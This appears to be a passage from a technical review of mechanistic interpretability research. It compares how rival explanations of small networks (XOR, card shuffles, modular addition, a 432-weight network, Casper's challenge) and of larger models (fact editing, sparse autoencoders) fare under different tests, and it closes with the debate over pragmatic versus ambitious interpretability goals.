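In each test so far, someone proposes an explanation and then scores it. A perfect score would be more convincing if no incompatible explanation could also get one. Checking this is hard for a language model, because nobody can list all the possible explanations, but possible for a very small network.

### Every explanation of XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two layers of three units between the inputs and the output. They examined two ways of explaining such a network.

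A researcher can look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers when run alone. An interpretation passed if it assigned each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. Alternatively, a researcher can propose an algorithm first and then use interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs, to look for units that hold its variables. An algorithm passed if it correctly predicted the result of every swap.

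| Question | Answers with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 |
| What does each unit in the circuit do? | 536 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two tested |
| Which units hold the algorithm's variables? | 159 for the two algorithms together |

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, some of which clearly conflict. One unit in the circuit's second layer is on when the answer is 1 and off when it is 0, and another does the opposite. In one interpretation, the output copies the first unit and ignores the second, while in another it reverses the second and ignores the first. Both interpretations are correct for all four possible inputs, but someone who wanted to disable the behaviour would cut a different unit depending on which one they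 believed.

The totals overstate the number of real disagreements because some differences are less serious. Two of the 24 interpretations disagree only about what a unit would do if two earlier units took a combination of values that never occurs. The algorithm search also counted "A or B, and not both" separately from "not (both or neither)", although when applied to the same units these differ only in whether "on" means yes or no.

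Interventions also removed many candidates. In this second network, 114,230 interpretations matched the activations, but only 12 combinations of an algorithm and a set of units passed the interchange test.

Larger networks had more passing explanations. Among networks with at least one, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm in the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true circuit counts are higher because the search skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network.

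Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower loss reduced the number of algorithms only modestly.

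XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so this is limited evidence about large models.

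### Three accounts of a card shuffle

Researchers have also reached conflicting explanations without an exhaustive search. In this case, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone.

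The networks have one layer of ReLU units. Each unit adds two numbers, one that depends on the first shuffle and one that depends on the second, then applies ReLU to the sum. A final set of weights turns the activations into a score for each possible answer. The dispute is about how these numbers produce the right answer. It is easier to follow with three cards, which have only six shuffles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. If the three card positions are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle corresponds to a way of moving the triangle onto itself: leaving it alone, rotating it by a third or two thirds of a turn, or flipping it over in one of three ways. Each movement has its own 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement.

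To score a possible answer, the network supposedly multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, then adds the two numbers on the diagonal. The right answer leaves the identity matrix, which scores 2. A wrong answer leaves either a flip, which scores 0, or a rotation, which scores −1.

For five cards, the main network used 4 × 4 matrices and a simpler rule for whether a shuffle is odd or even. Scores calculated from these accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's actual scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the activations that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched the two separate matrices made no difference.

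In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the odd-even rule. They argued that the network works by elimination. For example, two units might check whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 3. Suppose the first shuffle moves this card to position p, and the second shuffle moves whatever is in position q to position 3. The card ends up in position 3 exactly when p equals q.

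The units give each position a number, say 1, 0 or −1, and together they calculate the distance between the numbers for p and q, just as the six-weight network does. If the distance is not zero, they lower the scores of all answers that would put the card in position 3, relative to the rest. Nine such checks, one for each pairing of card and position, leave only the right answer. The shuffles that move a given card to a given position form a coset.

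Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards. In nearly all the units, the numbers depended mainly on the coset, and removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Interventions also gave the expected results. Reversing the sign of the numbers for one shuffle reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs for both shuffles left it at 100%, as it should if the units measure a distance. They argued that matrix multiplication would not explain why replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss.

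Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. In their account, the number for each position is the height of a corner of the triangle, measured along some direction. The matrices move the corners, as in the first account, and which corner a unit measures depends only on where one card goes, as in the second. They added that all the units use the same direction, that every pair of corners has a unit, and that the final weights depend on the same corners.

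Suppose the heights are 1, 0 and −1. Then, for each of the 36 pairs of shuffles the network can receive, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1, up to a constant factor. These scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1 that matrix multiplication would give. The network could therefore produce the close match that Chughtai and colleagues found in the output scores without multiplying any matrices.

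With five cards, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. This helps explain why networks in the first paper learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The common set needs at least 25 units, one for each ordered pair of its five points. The other set has at least ten points, so it needs at least 100 units.

### Comparing the accounts with proofs

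Wu and colleagues tried to turn the accounts into compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy without running every input. They trained 100 networks on five cards. Running the networks on all 14,400 pairs took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that they were 100% accurate. A proof based on Wu and colleagues' own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, since it does not specify how ReLU units would do the multiplication.

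The average guarantee was 50.4%, but the proof guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 of them did not fit the explanation, because the units used different directions or some pairs of corners were missing. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proofs therefore failed mainly where the explanation was wrong, even though the two earlier descriptions of individual units fit all 100 networks.

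The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence because Wu and colleagues wrote that proof themselves and acknowledge that it may assume worse errors than necessary. One of them, Jason Gross, had also helped develop compact proofs, the test the team used to judge rival explanations.

Their check of the interventions is more damaging to the earlier evidence. They repeated them on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset account must be false there. The accuracies were:

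| Change to the network | Five cards | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had a similar effect in both cases. Using the absolute value also reduced the loss on the clock task, and the third account explains why this happens with cards. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the halves of x cancel when the network adds up its units. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore doubles the scores, which makes the network more confident when it is already right. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to confirm it.

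### When two explanations count as one

Counting conflicting explanations requires a rule for when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, the two XOR formulas above should count as one explanation, since they differ only in what "on" means. The third account of the card networks differs from the first two in more than wording, because 45 networks fit both earlier descriptions of the units but not the third.

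Nobody can examine every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use a statistical test that does not require knowing either explanation. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, each should come out closer about half the time. The score is

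congruity = 1 − |average number of wins for the variants − 1|

Each round has two comparisons, one for each network. If a network's own variant wins half of the comparisons, the average is one win per round and the score is 1. If the variant wins all of them, the average is two wins per round and the score is 0.

One experiment tested a similarity score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It used six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and 100 transformers made from each. Pairs of transformers from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect partial similarity as well as identity.

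They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Earlier researchers had found that the families use different circuits for this task. Comparisons within the two families gave average scores of 0.73 and 0.92, and comparisons between the families gave an average of 0.13. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if both used the same method.

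The test also depends on knowing which parts of a network don't matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits published by other researchers. If several circuits can explain the same behaviour, as in the XOR networks, choosing a different one would produce different variants and perhaps a different score.

### Choosing between explanations

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether researchers need a single explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network could similarly accept any explanation that lets them do so. This works only if the explanations have the same implications for the changes that person might make. The two readings of the XOR output imply cutting different units, so they don't meet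 this condition.

Another option is to tighten the test. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They would rather require an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also warn that a unique explanation may be unattainable, partly because searching for one takes so much computation.

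They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who cite the card-shuffling dispute as a motivation, offer a list of what to look for. An explanation must first describe a causal mechanism inside the network and make predictions that could turn out false. After that, they give most weight to three virtues:

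- **Simplicity**, which they measure by the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that could produce it.
- **Fruitfulness**, which is how well it predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary**, which means that no small edit would improve its accuracy by more than the edit adds to its complexity.

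The XOR interpretations do badly on the last of these, at least in spirit, because swapping one gate for another often changed none of the predictions. The longer list includes the use of general laws and unification, the ability to connect separate observations. The third account of the card networks does well on unification because it uses the same corners to explain the matrices, the cosets and the networks' preference for one set of matrices.

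Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Testable, with adjustable simplicity | No causal mechanism, and may fail on unusual inputs |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accuracy and simplicity | Easy to vary by adding more features |
| Circuits | Causal mechanism, testable by intervention | Little connection between circuits, and no general laws |
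| Compact proofs | Accuracy, simplicity and precision | Only moderate use of general laws, and no known way to apply them to large models |

They favour compact proofs because these reward both accuracy and simplicity, and because a useful guarantee generally requires a causal mechanism. But the ratings are the two authors' own judgements, and Jaburi helped apply compact proofs to the card networks. The comparison is also uneven, since the other three methods produce explanations, while compact proofs only evaluate existing ones.

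The framework has no formula for weighing one virtue against another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations that no rival beats on both accuracy and simplicity, but several explanations can meet that standard. For the card networks, running every pair gives the stronger guarantee, but the proof from the third account takes a third of the time, so neither beats the other on both.

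## Networks judged by more than one test

The tests are easiest to compare when researchers have applied several of them to the same network. Few such cases exist, because most groups use one test on networks they chose themselves. The five best-documented cases range from a network with 432 weights to autoencoders for large language models.

### The 432-weight network

ARC's AlgZoo network for lists of ten numbers has 16 units, and it finds the position of the second largest number 95.3% of the time. ARC could read part of the mechanism from the weights. Call the activations of two of the units p and q. When a new number x arrives, they change almost exactly as follows:

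new p = ReLU(p + q),  new q = ReLU(x − p − q)

For the list 3, 9, 7, the pair (p, q) starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0, 3), then (3, 6), then (9, 0). p holds the largest number before the newest one, q holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds p, and their sum is the largest number so far. Three more units build on these two, and two of the three compare the newest number with the largest number when one recent number is left out.

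Leaving out one number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. For 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out the 3 or the 7 keeps it at 9. The maxima found by leaving out each number in turn therefore show where the largest number is and how large the second largest is. ARC extended the pattern by hand to all ten positions and got a network that is right 99% of the time.

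That passes the weakest version of the hand-writing test. But the hand-built network needs 22 units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in it. Most of the 11 units that ARC had not worked out have denser connections, which makes them harder to interpret. ARC also has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and in January 2026 it challenged readers to find one.

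Two readers replied with partial explanations. One found a formula for four of the units, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in what these units receive from the previous step. But this reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern, and had not yet studied most of the other units.

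The second reader, Martin Keane, found that deleting almost any unit sharply lowers the accuracy, so the unexplained units must contribute to it. Keane describes the activations as moving along a spiral as the list goes on, with the output weights converting the angle into a position. ARC asked whether this description could be turned into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the calculation is linear, with a separate matrix for each of the 90 possible placements of the two largest numbers in a list of ten.

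When Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network was right 100% of the time. Its mistakes must therefore come from the eight smaller numbers, which this simplified picture leaves out. Someone who relied on the picture would estimate the accuracy at 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Sampling gives an estimate that close, on average, after about 20 runs.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution. ARC's algorithm that beats sampling works on wide networks with random weights, so it is not much help here.

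### Modular addition

Researchers often cite a network trained to do modular addition as the best example of one that is fully understood. The task is to add two numbers on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that does this on a clock with 113 hours.

They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It does this on five dials at once, each of which arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle. The score for a possible answer c is roughly

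score(c) = sum over the five dials of cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers on that dial. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1, for a total of 5 if the dials count equally. On a single dial, a wrong answer can lie very close to the right one. With the five dials this network uses, an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The explanation did very well when Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network:

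| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 best-understood units with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the output scores with the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions that the explanation uses | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without those directions. The substitutes in the third and fourth rows perform better than the original. This suggests that the rest of the network's activity is mostly noise for this task, but it also means the explanation describes a slightly better network than the real one.

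Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, checked the same explanation step by step. They tested whether each step of the network computes what the explanation predicts, and whether the network's answer stays the same when the explanation's version of a step replaces the network's. The explanation passed both checks perfectly when they counted two intermediate results as equal if they led to the same answer. When they instead compared the middle step's results rounded to one decimal place, the explanation failed on essentially every input. The network's intermediate values therefore differ from the predicted ones in ways that don't affect its answers.

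The explanation of the MLP had a more basic gap. Adding angles requires products, since cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, but a ReLU unit can only add up its inputs and set negative totals to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products come out of the MLP, but not how its units make them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that this leaves the layer unexplained by the standard of compact proofs, because what it does can only be verified by running it on every pair of inputs.

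They explained the layer in a simpler kind of transformer, which adds on a 59-hour clock and always pays equal attention to both numbers. It averages the two points on each dial. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 2 and 4 points towards 3, and doubling that angle gives the right answer, 6. The MLP does the doubling. Each unit responds when the average points roughly in the unit's own direction, and it raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. With enough units facing in all directions, the sum is close to an integral that has an exact solution:

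∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ is a unit's direction, which ranges over the full circle, and k is the angle between consecutive numbers. The trained units act like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

For the four dials in the main network, the layer's real output differs from the integral by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues proved that the difference is at most 48–70%, using a calculation that grows with the number of units, not the number of input pairs. They consider any bound below 100% informative. The bound is loose mainly because the units are unevenly spaced. Having too many units in one direction partly makes up for having too few in the next, but the proof cannot account for this. The account also requires every unit to use the same dial for its input and output, which was true in only 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

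The proof attempt also led Yip and colleagues to find that each unit responds weakly to a second dial that turns twice as fast. This response strengthens the right answer exactly where averaging fails, which is when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the dial, such as 3 and 9 on a 12-hour clock. Their average is at the centre and points nowhere, so the averaging method should give weak scores for such pairs. But a formula without this weakness explains 98% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 86% for a formula with it. Someone who looked only at the outputs would therefore have concluded that the network doesn't average.

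Researchers have also written weights by hand for networks without attention. In 2023, Andrey Gromov gave a formula for the weights of a network whose units square their summed input instead of applying ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) sets every weight of a ReLU network to the cosine of some angle, with random directions for the units, and proves that the chance of a right answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Each unit's output angle is the sum of its two input angles. When the input angles are equal, this matches the doubling that Yip and colleagues found. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for three constructions, two of which use square waves in place of some or all of the cosines. All three work, so a trained network's success at the task can't show which of them it resembles.

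### Casper's transformer challenge

Nanda and colleagues had the advantage of choosing their own task. In February 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper removed that advantage by publishing two trained networks and asking others to explain them. The second network was a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and answers 0 or 1. Casper had labelled the training data with a secret rule, and entrants had to find both the rule and the network's mechanism. The network follows the rule for 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

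Two researchers found a mechanism in about 24 hours of work. They first fixed the attention at its average values, which left 92.7% of the answers correct. In this simplified network, each number adds a fixed amount to two totals, and the answer is 1 if both totals pass a threshold. They tested the part after attention by causal scrubbing, and the full network still got 94.1% of pairs right. They also pushed the activations in random directions and predicted the resulting answers. The predictions held for small pushes but soon failed as the pushes grew.

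They argued that nobody could recover the secret rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it. They thought it had instead memorised the rough shapes that the rule produces on a grid of all pairs, and filled in the gaps between examples. Casper accepted the solution, with the qualification that it did not recover the rule. He agreed that this did not count against interpretability in general, but thought it weakened the hope that people could extract new knowledge from networks.

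A later entrant, who had the rule to work from, described a more orderly mechanism. The first number is fixed along each row of the grid, and the colour changes at most twice in a row. Particular units colour the left part, the right part or all of a row. Four units chosen from 1,024 were enough to match 98.7% of the network's answers. The entrant also found that attention contributes to the answers, although the first team had expected it to be mostly noise. With every attention head but one fixed at its average, the network gave its usual answer for 97.1% of pairs, compared with 92.9% when all were fixed. The first team's swaps could not have revealed this, because they tested only what happens after attention.

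The same entrant then wrote weights by hand for a transformer that follows the secret rule perfectly. This shows that a transformer can implement the rule, but it is weak evidence about how Casper's network works, since that network gets 1.4% of pairs wrong. The hand-written version also uses a somewhat different set of units from those the entrant had found in the trained network. The entrant acknowledged that a plausible algorithm could still be the wrong one, and that there was no known correct mechanism to check it against.

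### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Tracing and editing a language model give almost unrelated results, although the two tests should agree. Meng and colleagues used tracing, their experiment with noise and restored activations, to choose which layer to edit with ROME. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability they recovered by restoring the activations around a given layer. Then they edited that layer and measured how much the probability of a new, false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

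At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 changed them successfully.

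ROME almost always succeeds, so its scores vary little and leave tracing little to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. The large share of variation due to the choice of layer probably reflects mostly the failures in that last layer. But they report the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so ROME's high scores are unlikely to explain it.

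They also tried to bring the two tests closer together. Tracing adds noise to the subject's name and tests what restores the true answer, while ordinary editing leaves the name unchanged and inserts a false answer. In a variant they call fact forcing, the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted the success of these edits somewhat better, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

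One reply is that an edit can override a fact without touching the place where the model stores it. Suppose layer 16 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, although the stored fact is still in layer 16. Makelov and colleagues made this reply more specific by showing that ROME's edits resemble changes that activate an unused path. On this view, tracing may be right about where the fact is stored, and a successful edit is poor evidence of its location.

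Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reported a more hopeful result in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They identified the components that look up facts about a subject by studying the steps of the mechanism as well as the effect on the output, and then changed those components. The changes held up better when they asked for the fact in other formats, and retraining the model on the removed facts was harder. Knowing the mechanism may therefore help researchers remove a fact, which is harder than changing one answer.

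### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Sparse autoencoders can score well without being useful. They can recover nearly all of a model's loss when the score is measured against a baseline that badly damages the model, as the autoencoder for GPT-4 did. If autoencoders divide activations into the concepts a model uses, their features should also help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

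*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Some were standard, such as reconstruction error, while others tested practical uses, such as making a model forget a topic without damaging its other knowledge. Autoencoders that improved on the standard measures did not reliably improve on the practical ones. One design, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the standard measures but was much better at keeping concepts separate.

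Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared autoencoders with simpler tools in March 2025. The title of the resulting post, listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, includes "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks" and the team's decision to give such research lower priority. The team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of request not in the training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the ordinary activations, did almost perfectly. Classifiers using a few autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost some relevant information.

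Comparing autoencoders with probes is a fair way to test which is better at detecting a given concept, but it is a harsh test of whether the autoencoder's features are real. The probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect, while the autoencoder has to describe everything with one dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, but poor for acting on concepts people can already name. A probe can't discover new concepts, because someone has to supply the labels.

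### Which tests should count

By the end of 2025, such results had divided the field over its goals. In December, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had led the work on modular addition, but the team now argued against making complete explanations the main goal. They proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest method first, even if that is just prompting. They would judge an explanation by whether it helps with the task.

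Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared full understanding of a network to knowing how a program works when debugging it, because someone who knows why a program fails can fix the cause and not just the symptom. He also thought researchers could measure progress without practical tasks, by finding ever smaller circuits that still do the job when everything else is ablated.

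ARC sides with the researchers who aim to understand networks completely, but argues that they have put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding huge ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand a 432-weight network trained on one of them.

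In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards the pragmatic position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would focus on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Work on tools that turn activations into text was progressing better, and Anthropic already uses these tools as the basis for monitoring its models. Lindsey did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

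The pragmatic standard exposed a weakness in autoencoders that the loss recovered had not revealed. But a linear probe passes the same test without explaining anything, and the integral that Yip and colleagues found would fail it because knowing the integral doesn't help anyone add. Practical tasks also need right answers to score against, such as labels for harmful requests. Researchers can't label a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, which is where a full explanation would be most useful. The ambitious side's best explanations, however, still cover only very small networks.

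The table compares the five cases. "Not tried" means that no published attempt is known.

| Test | 432-weight network | Modular addition | Casper's transformer | Stored facts | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing weights by hand | Passed for the task, failed for the mechanism | Passed for the task, in very wide networks | Passed for the rule, unclear for the mechanism | Not tried | Not tried |
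| Predicting activations or outputs | Passed for four units | Passed | Passed | Not tried | Passed, but so did features of random networks |
| Replacing or removing parts | Not tried | Passed | Passed in part | Passed (tracing) | Passed against zeroing, failed against smaller models |
| Checking intermediate steps | Not tried | Passed or failed, depending on rounding | Passed in part | Not tried | Failed to beat single units |
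| Changing behaviour on purpose | Not tried | Not tried | Passed for small changes, failed for large ones | Passed, but tracing did not predict where | Failed to beat prompting |
| Description length | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Passed only if errors are left out |
| Short proof | Not tried | Passed weakly, for one layer of a simpler network | Not tried | Not tried | Failed for whole models |
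| Estimate without running | Failed | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Practical task | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Failed to beat linear probes |
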